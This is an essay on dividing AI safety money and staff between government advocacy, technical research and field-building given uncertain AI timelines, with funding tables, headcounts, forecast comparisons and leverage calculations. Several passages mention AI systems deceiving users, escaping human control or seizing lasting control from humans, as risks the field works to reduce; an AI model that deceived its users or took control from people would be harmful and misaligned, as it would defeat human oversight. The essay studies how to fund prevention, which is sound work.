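# Dividing AI safety money and people between government engagement and technical research when timelines are uncertain

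## The choice, the options and where resources go now

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm, including permanent loss of human control over them. The field is small, with about 1,100 people in 2025 by the most recent headcount, and a handful of large donors supply most of its philanthropic money. Both people and money can go into persuading governments, technical research, or recruiting and training, and donors can also save money for later. The best use depends partly on when AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, which nobody knows.

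A funder with $10 million could pay a team to brief legislators in Washington for several years, or back a laboratory that looks for ways to catch AI models deceiving their users. She could also fund a fellowship that retrains physicists as safety researchers, or keep the money invested and decide in 2029. An engineer with savings and a free year has much the same options, except that he can't save the year for later.

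### Why the date matters

An intelligence explosion is a period of very fast AI progress that begins once AI systems do most AI research themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, estimates that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. On the trends of early 2025, the number of AI workers of a given ability that the world could run was growing about 25-fold a year, because the cost of running a model fell roughly tenfold while the stock of chips for running models grew about two and a half times. If human and AI research effort were equal at the start of a year, by the end of it AI effort would be 25 times larger and human effort almost unchanged, so total effort would have grown thirteenfold. The paper concludes that a century of technological progress would probably fit into less than ten years.

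That conclusion depends on the trends holding until AI effort catches up with human effort, and the paper predicts slower gains where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development. But even a much smaller speed-up would matter for a funder's choice, because governments do not speed up when technology does. In the paper's replay of the twentieth century at ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide on his reply to Khrushchev. Legislatures would still meet on their usual schedules. Some preparations, such as reforming slow institutions or agreeing to share power, can only be made before the explosion.

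The unknown date is therefore a deadline, and the options need different amounts of time to meet it. A law takes time to draft, pass and enforce. A student may need years to become a useful researcher, and invested money does nothing if the crucial decisions are over before anyone spends it. Michael Dickens, who wrote a survey of the field for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, judges that the large majority of current safety work is most useful if the date is at least two decades away. Coefficient Giving, the field's largest funder, has started to hedge against a much earlier date. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes a team that plans specifically for transformative AI within the next few years, while the other AI teams plan for a range of timelines.

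### The options

Government engagement, or advocacy, means briefing, lobbying and campaigning aimed at the people who make or enforce national policy. Policy research means working out which rules would be good. Counts of the field often group both under "governance", and one person may do both, but the work they produce is different. A policy researcher writes a paper comparing licences for large training runs with liability for the harm they cause. An advocate persuades a senator's staff to put one of these policies into a bill, and explains it again when the staff change. Drafting the bill falls somewhere between the two. Dickens counts it as advocacy, as work that puts research into practice, and reports that few people do it.

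Technical research develops methods that make AI systems safe or show whether they are, such as tests for dangerous abilities and tools for reading a model's internal workings. Field-building means recruiting, training and organising people who will later do research or policy work. Its benefits come through that work, so they arrive later than the benefits of funding the work directly. Funders can also hold the money, which keeps all of these options open but supports none of them yet.

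### What the next dollar adds

The funder needs to know the marginal value of each option, which is the good that her $10 million would add to what others already do. Whether technical research has done more good than advocacy so far hardly matters to her choice, because average value, total good divided by total spending, can differ from marginal value. Suppose a laboratory has spent $100 million and produced ten useful techniques, an average of one for every $10 million. If it pursued its best ideas first, the next $10 million may produce only a third of a technique. Meanwhile, an advocacy group with a poor average record may lack only a lawyer who can turn its proposal into an amendment.

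Economists call this falling-off diminishing returns, and it applies to grantmakers as well as laboratories. *Regranting in 2026* (2026), a defence of giving budgets to part-time grantmakers, claims that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. The claim comes from supporters of the practice and no measurement backs it, but the reasoning is sound, because a newcomer knows a few good projects that a full-time professional has never come across.

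The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant or the work. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory. Another $10 million from our funder might let Redwood do more. It might also lead Coefficient Giving to give $10 million less, in which case her true contribution is whatever Coefficient Giving does with the money it saves. But Coefficient Giving expects to keep turning down many good proposals, and it names staff time as the main limit on its impact, so some decent projects would otherwise get no money at all. The engineer has to make the same comparison with whoever would otherwise have taken her job.

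Neglectedness is how little money or effort an option receives relative to its importance. Dickens, arguing for work on AI and animals, uses a common rule of thumb that the value of an extra dollar may fall in inverse proportion to the funding an option already has. Under that rule, if two options matter equally and respond equally well to money, the one with a tenth of the funding returns ten times as much per extra dollar. The better-funded option would have to be ten times as important, or ten times as easy to advance, to match it.

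Nobody has shown that returns in AI safety follow this curve. A very small field may be too small to achieve anything, in which case the next dollar does less good than the rule implies. Other funders may also have stayed away for good reason. The options also depend on each other, because advocates need research to have something specific to ask for, and companies may not use a safety technique unless they are required to.

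### Where the money goes

The fullest public account of current giving is the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), which the funding platform Manifund updated on 1 November 2026. Its rows add up to about $570 million for 2025 and about $1.85 billion expected for 2026. Both totals count some money twice because the big funders also give through the small ones.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | Stated focus | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
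|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B | Technical research, security, field-building, some policy | Its own statement |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Biological and cyber resilience, model safety, AI's effects on young people | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | Advice to large donors, and its own funds | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
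| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems | Its own ceiling, across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100M | Safety and governance capacity in Asia and Europe | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | Mixed, including efforts to restrict AI | Its own totals |
| Seven smaller funders | $32M | $138M | Mixed | Mostly Manifund's estimates |

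Funding has grown, although the figures in several rows are uncertain. Coefficient Giving reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and that it is on course to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, more than in all of 2025. New donors account for little of this growth so far. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) observed that the big funders, except the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time.

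None of these totals is broken down by option, which is what our funder most wants to know. Coefficient Giving's figures combine "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", a label that doesn't mention policy, although Coefficient Giving has people working on AI policy in Washington. Manifund reaches its higher figure of $409 million by adding two public grant lists, $324 million from Coefficient Giving's AI fund and $85 million from a second fund for global catastrophic risks. The first list's total is smaller than Coefficient Giving's own total for 2025, and Manifund notes that the public database leaves out several large grants. An error of tens of millions of dollars may be small for Coefficient Giving, but it could be larger than all philanthropic spending on advocacy.

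The individual grants that Coefficient Giving names go mostly to research. It approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, and $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute to bring top mathematicians into AI safety. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is expected to receive $68 million over three years. None of the examples is an advocacy group. This is weak evidence about the overall split, since small teams would be left out of a post about very large grants anyway.

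Dickens's survey comes closest to a direct comparison. Its executive summary, prepared by Rethink Priorities staff, mentions 34 areas of interest and 77 organisations. It cites "quick estimates" that implementation, meaning advocacy, drafting and communication, receives less than 10% of the funding that goes to all research. Dickens himself is more cautious. He writes that he made no serious attempt to estimate the funding volumes, had three months and no background in policy, and closely examined only two areas, advocacy on extinction risk and the effects of AI on animals. The survey also predates the growth of 2026. A funder can conclude from it that advocacy received much less money than research, but the 10% figure is too rough to use in a calculation.

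AI companies also fund a good deal of safety research, and Dickens thinks their policy spending goes mostly towards opposing safety regulation. Counting company money alongside philanthropy would make technical research look less neglected and advocacy for regulation look more neglected.

Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the tilt towards research to the field's first institutions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, whose members saw aligning AI with human values as an extremely difficult technical problem. Campaigners framed climate change and animal welfare early on as social problems, whereas AI safety developed as the project of a small elite, which later pushed its members towards policy as well. If this account is right, the present division of resources owes a lot to who entered the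 field first, and a new funder need not assume that it came from a careful comparison of the options.

### Where the people work

Headcounts separate the options a little better than dollars do. Dickens relies on a headcount by Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington. Green-Lowe used the public websites of US organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, to sort staff by job title. He classed researchers, fellows and policy analysts as research, and government relations and communications staff as advocacy, then divided managers and support staff between the two in proportion. He counted 202.5 full-time equivalents in AI governance research and 55.75 in advocacy, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate, and he is confident that the true ratio is between three and four.

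The count leaves out technical researchers, field-builders, government employees and most professors, as well as Epoch AI and Green-Lowe's own staff of ten. Green-Lowe shares the list only on request, so few people can check how he sorted the names. He also had a stake in the result, because most of the field's institutional donors had turned his group down. Some researchers also brief officials, which a count by job title misses. Green-Lowe adjusts for this by assuming that every researcher spends a tenth of the week on advocacy and is half as effective at it as a professional advocate, which lowers the ratio to almost three to one.

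He concludes from this ratio that there should be fewer policy researchers than advocates, because a researcher who makes advocates more effective does good in proportion to the number of advocates. The inverse rule supports the same conclusion, since 3.6 to 1 is the right split only if a 1% increase in policy researchers does 3.6 times as much good as a 1% increase in advocates. But officials and company staff read some policy research directly, without going through the advocates on his list, and one good paper can serve every advocate at once, in several countries. The ratio is a fair reason to expect more from the next advocate than from the next policy researcher, but it doesn't show where the balance should end up or how advocacy compares with technical research.

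The best source for that comparison is Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), which covers the whole world. McAleese used an AI search tool to find organisations, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. He counted 620 full-time equivalents in technical work and 489 in non-technical work, up from about 300 and 100 in his estimate for 2022. By these numbers, non-technical work has grown much faster and is less neglected than it was.

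"Everything else" combines several kinds of work, however. By category, his table lists 79 people in advocacy, 161 in research, 223 in "governance" and 26 in forecasting, whistleblower support and company monitoring. The governance group includes 85 people at the UK AI Security Institute, the European AI Office and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, who are public officials and therefore the people advocates try to reach. The other 138 work in think tanks, company policy teams and campaign groups. If all 138 were researchers, the worldwide ratio of researchers to advocates would be 3.8 to 1, close to Green-Lowe's figure for the United States, but if they were all advocates, advocates would outnumber researchers. The largest employer among them, the Centre for the Governance of AI, mostly does research, which makes the 3.8 to 1 ratio more plausible.

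The technical total also has faults. It counts Apart Research, a research organisation, twice, with 10 people and then with 40. One reader who works in academic safety research objected that McAleese had counted the people at AI safety organisations and missed many who do the same work in ordinary university departments. Another, from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people McAleese had listed there worked on the risks in question. McAleese accepted much of the criticism. Errors of this size would matter for estimating a growth rate, but they do not change the conclusion that technical researchers outnumber advocates several times over.

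Neither count lists field-building separately. Green-Lowe excludes it, and McAleese counts the training programme SERI MATS, with its 20 staff, as technical research. The clearest recent figures come from one organisation, BlueDot Impact, which runs courses and makes small grants to newcomers. Manifund found that BlueDot had given $9.15 million in 1,276 grants by November 2026, about $7,200 each, and that it had grown from 6 to 20 staff in six months, according to BlueDot's chief executive.

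On McAleese's figures, the engineer with a free year would join either 620 technical researchers or 79 advocates. If the two kinds of work mattered equally and the inverse rule held, she would have to be about eight times as good at research as at advocacy for research to be the better choice. Some engineers are that much better at research. The two kinds of work may also differ in importance, which headcounts don't measure.

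The funder next turns her beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive into weights for plans that assume different dates, such as 2028 and 2040. She then estimates what each option would add, starting with government engagement, including which governments to approach and when, followed by technical research and then training. With those estimates, she can decide how much to spend now and how much to hold back. Finally, she divides her money among the options to form a portfolio and decides in advance what results or events would make her change it.

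## Turning timeline beliefs into weights for planning

Timelines are a person's probabilities for when transformative AI, or fully automated AI research, will arrive. People usually summarize them as one year, most often the median, by which they think arrival is as likely as not. That year alone is of little use to a funder, because two people who both name 2032 may disagree widely about the chance that a grant that produces results in 2029 will come too late.

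### Why a single year misleads

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many news outlets reported the year as a firm prediction. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later.

In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) uses a later forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's first author, to show how much information is lost when a forecast is reduced to a single year. Kokotajlo's most likely year for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2028, but he gave it only a 27% chance of arriving by then. His median was 2030, and his 80% interval, which leaves out a tenth of the probability at each end, ran from 2027 to some year after 2050. Ord divides the same forecast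 by US presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after and 24% for everything later. On those numbers, a policy group that planned only for the most likely term would have about a two-in-three chance of being wrong.

Subtracting one median date from another also gives a poor estimate of the time between two milestones. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates when AI will matter more to AI research than all the human researchers do, and when it will beat top experts at nearly everything. His medians are about three and a half years apart, but if the first milestone comes before 2035, he expects the second about 1.75 years later. Each milestone could take very long to reach, and these possible delays add up, which pushes the later median out. A funder who subtracted the medians would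 expect twice as much time between the milestones as Greenblatt does in the pre-2035 case.

### The forecasts and how they have moved

During 2025 many forecasters moved their timelines later. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt roughly halved his probability of full automation of AI research within three years. The coding agents released that winter were much better than most people had expected, and by spring 2026 Greenblatt had raised his probability of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He added that his numbers were unstable and that he had just moved them back towards later dates after another week of thought.

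Other forecasters also shortened their timelines. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI system meets that definition when a leading company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In July, the podcast host Rob Wiblin estimated in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the year's evidence had shortened his timelines by about one year. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that their timelines had become only slightly shorter.

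Three months later they changed their minds. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the acceleration, as of October 2026, to AI. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it otherwise would. Even in the most aggressive version of their August model, the chance of this happening by November was less than 4%. All of them now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows development.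 At that point a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI.

The 2027 date is still uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check it. People also still direct the research at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warned of possible modelling errors. Their methods give dates between February 2027 and mid-2028, but several start from the same few measurements at Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

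In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam objects to the whole approach. He points to data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI systems handle much shorter real research tasks than the forecasts imply. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly than the *AI 2027* scenario would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, because it has not published the same detail, and METR's study covers only Anthropic, so both could be right about the companies they looked at.

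The slowest prominent forecast comes from the expert panel of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose median for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050. Under the panel's demanding definition, AI must outperform the top tenth of professionals in 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost, according to Jason Lee's Korean comparison of forecasts, *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (2026). The fastest forecasts tend to come from company leaders. *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*, in Tom's Guide, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind moved his forecast from "five to 10 years" in December 2025 to 2028 or 2029 in October 2026, though he admits he chose some of his urgent language to make governments pay attention.

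| Forecast | Event it dates | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, early 2026 | AI that could take over if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific progress | Median 2038, 80% interval 3 to 100 years |
| Greenblatt's reply to Ord, spring 2026 | Full automation of AI research | About 25% within 2.5 years, 50% within 5 |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2026 | Automated Coder | Kokotajlo's median mid-2028 |
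| Forecasting Research Institute panel, in Lee | AI better than the top tenth of professionals at 90% of non-physical work | Median 2050 |
| Hassabis, in Tom's Guide, October 2026 | AGI, without a precise definition | 2028 or 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work | 35–65% before 2028 |

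Some of the gap between 2027 and 2050 comes from differing definitions. An AI system could take over research at Anthropic years before AI outperforms the best accountants and lawyers at a tolerable price. A funder who worries about an intelligence explosion should therefore focus more on the rows about research than on those about jobs.

Track records help a little in choosing between forecasters. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the latest dates slightly less weight, but it does not confirm the earliest ones, because a person can predict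 next year's benchmark scores well and still be wrong about when AI will run a laboratory by itself.

### Ord's broad timelines and Greenblatt's reply

Ord thinks it is a mistake to choose between the short-timeline and long-timeline camps. Well-informed people disagree, and anyone with a narrow range of dates has to assume that most of those who disagree are wrong. Many of the experts also have wide ranges themselves. He therefore recommends a broad distribution to everyone, and his own is broader than Kokotajlo's. The evidence from Todd suggests that some groups deserve more trust than others, which somewhat weakens the argument from disagreement, but the experts' wide ranges are still a reason to keep a broad distribution.

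He warns policymakers against two mistakes when AI timelines are uncertain. The first is to pick whichever date suits them, like a mayor who hears that a volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. The second is to wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably happen only when events are already under way and blunt responses are all that remain.

Ord gives the opposite advice to people already working on AI safety. He thinks they hedge strongly against early arrival and may even be betting on it. If transformative AI comes in 2035, it will arrive two presidents from now. Different companies may be leading by then, and China may have built its own chip industry. Campaigners who warned in 2026 that the end was near may have lost their credibility. Ord would put less effort into plans that depend on today's politicians and more into work that takes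 five years or longer to produce results, such as founding a research field, writing a book or training students.

Ord supports this with a calculation. A book takes about five years to have its effect, and he gives transformative AI about a one in five chance of arriving within that time. If early arrival would make the book worthless, its expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be, so it remains the best option as long as it is at least 1.25 times as good as the best quick alternative. Greenblatt gives full automation of AI research a 50% chance within five years. If automation would make the book worthless, his estimate means the book has to be twice as good as the quick alternative. Ord also accepts that work done now gets extra value from being more neglected, so a slow project has to be better still. He guesses that someone whose best option takes five to ten years to produce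 results should still choose it about half the time.

Greenblatt's reply, posted under Ord's essay, accepts that timelines are broad but still concludes that most people (weighted by the quality of their work) should aim at short ones. He argues that if AI arrives early, fewer people will have worked on the problem, and those who have can aim more precisely because less will have changed since they began. He also thinks that early arrival is more dangerous, and that effort usually makes more difference when the danger is greater. Work aimed at 2028 usually remains useful if AI comes in 2038, he adds, while work aimed at 2038 tends to help less if AI comes in 2028. His largest concession is to people trying to improve the world after a safe transition, since their work may matter more on long timelines, though he is unsure about that too.

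Nobody has measured how the field divides its effort between short and long timelines. Ord suspects it favours early dates, while Dickens judged that most current work suits a date at least two decades away. They may be looking at different parts of the field. Either way, a funder who tries to correct an imbalance in one direction can't be confident that the imbalance exists.

### Weighting the periods

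Planners need to estimate when the choices that determine how AI turns out will be made, as well as when the technology will arrive. Some of these choices were made before 2026. Others will come shortly before or after AI takes over its own research, and if that goes well, people will keep deciding for years how to use what they have built. Decision importance is the share of these choices that falls in a given period. Greenblatt has put it at roughly 15% before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% after 2036. This distribution is noticeably later than his forecasts for the technology.

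A unit of effort may also change the outcome more if AI arrives in some periods than in others. This effect per unit of effort is called leverage. The "decision importance, adjusted for leverage" calculation multiplies each period's importance by its leverage and rescales the results to add up to 100%. The standard version uses leverage multipliers of 3 before 2029, 1 for the two middle periods and 1/3 after 2036.

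| Period | Importance | Multiplier | Product | Weight | Weight with equal multipliers | Weight with multipliers of 1.5, 1, 1 and 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 45 | 44% | 15% | 24% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 25 | 24% | 25% | 27% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 20 | 19% | 20% | 21% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% | 40% | 28% |

With equal multipliers, the weights are the same as the importance figures, and the years after 2036 matter most. With the standard multipliers, the period before 2029 matters most, at 44%. With multipliers half as strong, the four periods have nearly equal weight. The choice of multipliers therefore affects the answer more than any plausible correction to the second decimal of a timeline forecast, and the multipliers are the weakest part of the calculation. They come from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024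 internal survey at Coefficient Giving, and the person who adapted them says they could be badly wrong.

Greenblatt's reasons for high leverage apply to worlds where AI arrives before 2029, but the calculation applies the multiplier to every decision made before 2029, even in worlds where AI arrives in 2040 and there is plenty of time to reverse it.

The weights can affect a choice such as whether to get a master's degree. Suppose the engineer with savings wants to move into policy. She could start work in January 2027, or study public policy until December 2028 and then be 40% more effective each year through 2036. After that, the degree no longer makes a difference because employers look at the rest of her record.

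For someone who plans around a median arrival date at the end of 2033, the two options are equal, because she gets either seven years of work without the degree or five years at 1.4 times the effect with it. With Greenblatt's importance figures and equal leverage, the degree is slightly better. Going straight to work scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60, while the degree scores nothing before 2029 and then 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. With the standard multipliers, going straight to work scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90 and the degree still scores 63.

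The answer reverses once work before 2029 has more than 1.2 times the leverage of work in the following eight years, which is far below the multiplier of 3. The degree is therefore the worse choice for anyone who thinks the next two years offer even moderately more leverage. With the full multiplier of 3, the degree would have to double her effectiveness to break even. The answer is almost as sensitive to the importance figures. If the share before 2029 were 18% rather than 15%, with the difference coming out of the years to 2036, the degree would lose by 58.8 to 60 even with equal leverage. Greenblatt settled on the 15% before METR's report. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so his estimate may well have moved by more than three points since.

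The example leaves out some advantages of the degree. A student can do useful work during her studies, and she can drop out if events speed up. If nothing dramatic happens before 2029, she will be glad to have the qualification. A research project designed for 2040 is riskier, because she has to guess what AI will look like by then.

The funder can use the weights in the same way. Suppose one grant does a steady amount of good from now on, and another does nothing until 2029. Under the standard multipliers, the slower grant misses 44% of the weight, so it has to do about 1.8 times as much good as the first grant in the remaining periods to be worth as much overall. With equal multipliers, it misses only 15% and has to do about 1.2 times as much.

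### What success is worth at different dates

The argument that work has more leverage if timelines are short rests mostly on how much risk a person can remove. William MacAskill and Mia Taylor's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (Forethought, 2026) also considers how valuable the future would be once that risk is gone. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated at the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045.

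If an intelligence explosion happens in 2027, a current American company probably reaches it first, through fast improvements in software. Governments have adopted little AI by then, and no binding international agreement exists. If it happens in 2035, institutions have had almost another decade to get used to AI, and the explosion is probably slower, which leaves more time to react. By 2045, China is about as likely to lead as the United States.

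MacAskill and Taylor then separate two ways of doing good. Takeover impact is the reduction in takeover risk (the probability that AI systems seize lasting control from humans) multiplied by the value of the future if they don't. Trajectory impact is the improvement in that future's value multiplied by the probability of avoiding takeover. For example, a team that makes AI models easier to monitor has takeover impact, while one that makes it harder for a small group to stage a coup with AI has trajectory impact.

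To compare how much an AI takeover would matter at each date, Taylor and MacAskill each estimated the chance of a near-best future if no takeover happens. They multiplied four probabilities: avoiding an extreme concentration of power, avoiding other catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, putting people with good enough values in charge, and avoiding a failure to reflect on those values or reconcile them. Taylor's figures for 2027 are 76%, 97%, 57% and 50%, which give 0.21. Her figures for 2035 are 80%, 96%, 65% and 55%, which give 0.27. By her estimates, a future without takeover is worth 29% more in the 2035 case. MacAskill is far more pessimistic about values and gets 0.044 for 2027 and 0.068 for 2035, an increase of 54%.

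A person who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would have to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. MacAskill and Taylor find it plausible that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once could do this, and they advise such people to focus on shorter timelines. They conclude that funders should instead focus on scenarios nearer 2035. If AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, the field will run short of capable people long before it runs short of money, because new organisations need time to hire and train. More time allows spending to grow, and in a slower intelligence explosion donors might also hire human-level AI workers in large numbers.

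For trajectory impact, they tentatively favour scenarios around 2045. More time to prepare makes avoiding takeover more likely, so an improvement to the future is more likely to matter. They are unsure whether people could improve the future more or less on that timeline.

MacAskill and Taylor call their note rough, describe several of its numbers as "illegible guesses", and say that the same exercise on a different day could have ranked the 2027 case highest. Taylor's four factors for 2045 (75%, 95%, 55% and 40%) also multiply to about 0.16, not the 0.14 given in the note. With the correct product, she would value the 2035 case about 75% above the 2045 case instead of 93%, and the order of the dates would stay the same.

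They sensibly ask readers to keep the idea and distrust the quantities, but the quantities show how large a correction the idea might require. If a good outcome is worth 29% to 54% more around 2035 than in 2027, and the multiplier of 3 before 2029 doesn't already account for this, it should fall to between 1.9 and 2.3. With a multiplier of 2, the weights become 34%, 28%, 23% and 15%. Two thirds of the weight now falls after the first period, but the period before 2029 still has the largest share, and the engineer should still skip the degree.

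The note also deliberately leaves out probability. A funder who thinks full automation is twice as likely around 2027 as around 2035, and who could reduce risk equally in both cases, should still focus on 2027, because a factor of two outweighs a 54% difference in value. Some forecasters have held beliefs like this since November. But the funder would have only about a year to spend the money well, and MacAskill and Taylor advised funders to focus on 2035 because that is difficult.

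### Which timelines to act on

In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney lists neglectedness and predictability as reasons to plan for short timelines, much as Greenblatt does, along with the greater danger of early arrival and the ease of switching to slower plans later. His reasons to plan for long timelines are growing careers, work that has to happen in sequence, better political prospects, better chances of success for people who think disaster is likely, and the hope of an excellent future rather than a merely safe one. He notes that the last reason weakens if autocracies are more likely to lead AI development later.

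Two of Greenblatt's considerations can favor different timelines, depending on how dangerous AI is overall. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving early and a 70% chance of arriving late. If takeover risk is 40% in the early case and 5% in the late one, early arrival contributes 12 of the 15.5 percentage points of total risk, so someone who wants to prevent disaster should work on the early case. Suppose instead that the risks are 95% and 60%. Late arrival then accounts for almost all the futures in which humans keep control, and effort probably changes more where the outcome is open than where failure is nearly certain. Greenblatt's argument that riskier worlds offer more leverage works in the first example but may fail in the second.

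The political consideration depends on the country and the year. Delaney suggests that people who think the Trump administration is unusually unlikely to listen to safety advocates may do better to plan for a later administration. Careers matter because much of the field is young. A junior official in 2026 may run a department by 2036, and would then have far more influence over any important decisions still to be made.

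Delaney finds the reasons for short timelines slightly stronger, and suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of one's distribution, the date before which one sees a 30% chance of arrival. In Greenblatt's spring forecast, that date is around the start of 2029. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic and says that in theory people should weigh their impact across all dates. He also thinks people with identical beliefs should specialise differently, with staff at AI companies and in key government posts concentrating on very early arrival and secondary-school students on later dates.

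Most of this weighting seems unnecessary on a simple argument. The work that matters if AI arrives soon has to happen now, while the work that matters if it arrives late can be done later. On this argument, everyone should work on short timelines today and turn to long ones if AI hasn't arrived by 2030.

The argument holds for work that pays off quickly. For example, nobody needs to write a briefing in 2026 for a senator who will take office in 2033. It fails for anything that has to grow, such as a movement. MacAskill and Taylor estimate that the effective altruism community, which has provided much of AI safety's support, has grown 10% to 25% a year. At those rates, a movement that starts three years late is between 25% and 49% smaller at every later date. A funder loses less than this by waiting, because invested money also grows in the meantime, but the engineer cannot save her working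 years for later. Delaney makes the same exception for community building, because it depends on steps that people cannot rush at the end.

Postponing slow work also assumes that people will find out early enough that they have time, but they learn this only gradually, as the early dates pass. Suppose the funder spends everything on short-timeline work until 2030, sees that AI research still needs people, and then backs a new research field that takes eight years to mature. She has lost little if full automation comes in 2045, but if it comes in 2035, the field will be three years too late. Had she started it in 2027, it would have been ready just in time. The case for postponing slow work is therefore weakest at the middle dates, where MacAskill and Taylor think a funder's money does most to prevent takeover.

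## What government engagement achieves and costs

Advocates reduce risk only if AI companies build or test their models differently as a result. For example, an advocate convinces a senator's adviser that AI systems could escape human control, and the senator prioritizes the issue. Congress then has to pass a bill, or the president has to sign a treaty, and an agency has to enforce the rules before companies change anything. The funder's $10 million pays mostly for the early steps.

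If access, belief, priority, law, enforcement and effect on developers each succeed half the time, only one attempt in 64 leads to a safer AI system. Nobody knows the real rates, and they depend on each other, because a senator who fought for a law will also press the agency to enforce it. Still, the arithmetic is a good reason to distrust counts of meetings, since a group may meet with every office in Washington and change nothing because the agency that should enforce its law has no staff.

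### What policymakers believe

In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the head of CeSIA, a French think tank that briefs officials on AI risk, sorts policymakers into four levels. A policymaker at Level 0 knows that serious people see a big problem. At Level 1 she believes that AI could kill or permanently disempower humanity. At Level 2 she pushes for safety measures, and at Level 3 she keeps pushing even when she has to make sacrifices or has no allies. He thinks the people who matter number between 100 and 1,000 worldwide, including advisers, top journalists and the officials who enforce laws. He estimates that most of them have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk.

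His organisation does this kind of work, so he has an interest in the conclusion. He discloses this and tells readers to discount his view. His evidence is mostly his own experience. He estimates that at least a third of the policymakers he has met in international forums had not reached Level 0. The share among policymakers generally could be higher, because officials who agree to meet an AI safety group are probably more curious than average.

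His figures for the US Congress are easier to check. By summer 2026, 40 members, about 7% of Congress, had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control. The number had doubled roughly every 5.5 months since early 2023, and at that rate every member would have discussed them within two years. But he places these discussions only at Level 0 or 1, and he counts roughly three members at Level 3. A politician risks little by talking about the subject. Some of the growth must also come from news about AI, which would have reached Congress without advocates.

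CeSIA also searched the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI governance. It found "cyber" in 518 of them, "superintelligence" (AI far more capable than any human) in 15 and "takeover" in one. The search matched exact words, so it missed organisations that described the same danger differently. A later reading found that about 7% of the submissions raised some form of loss of control.

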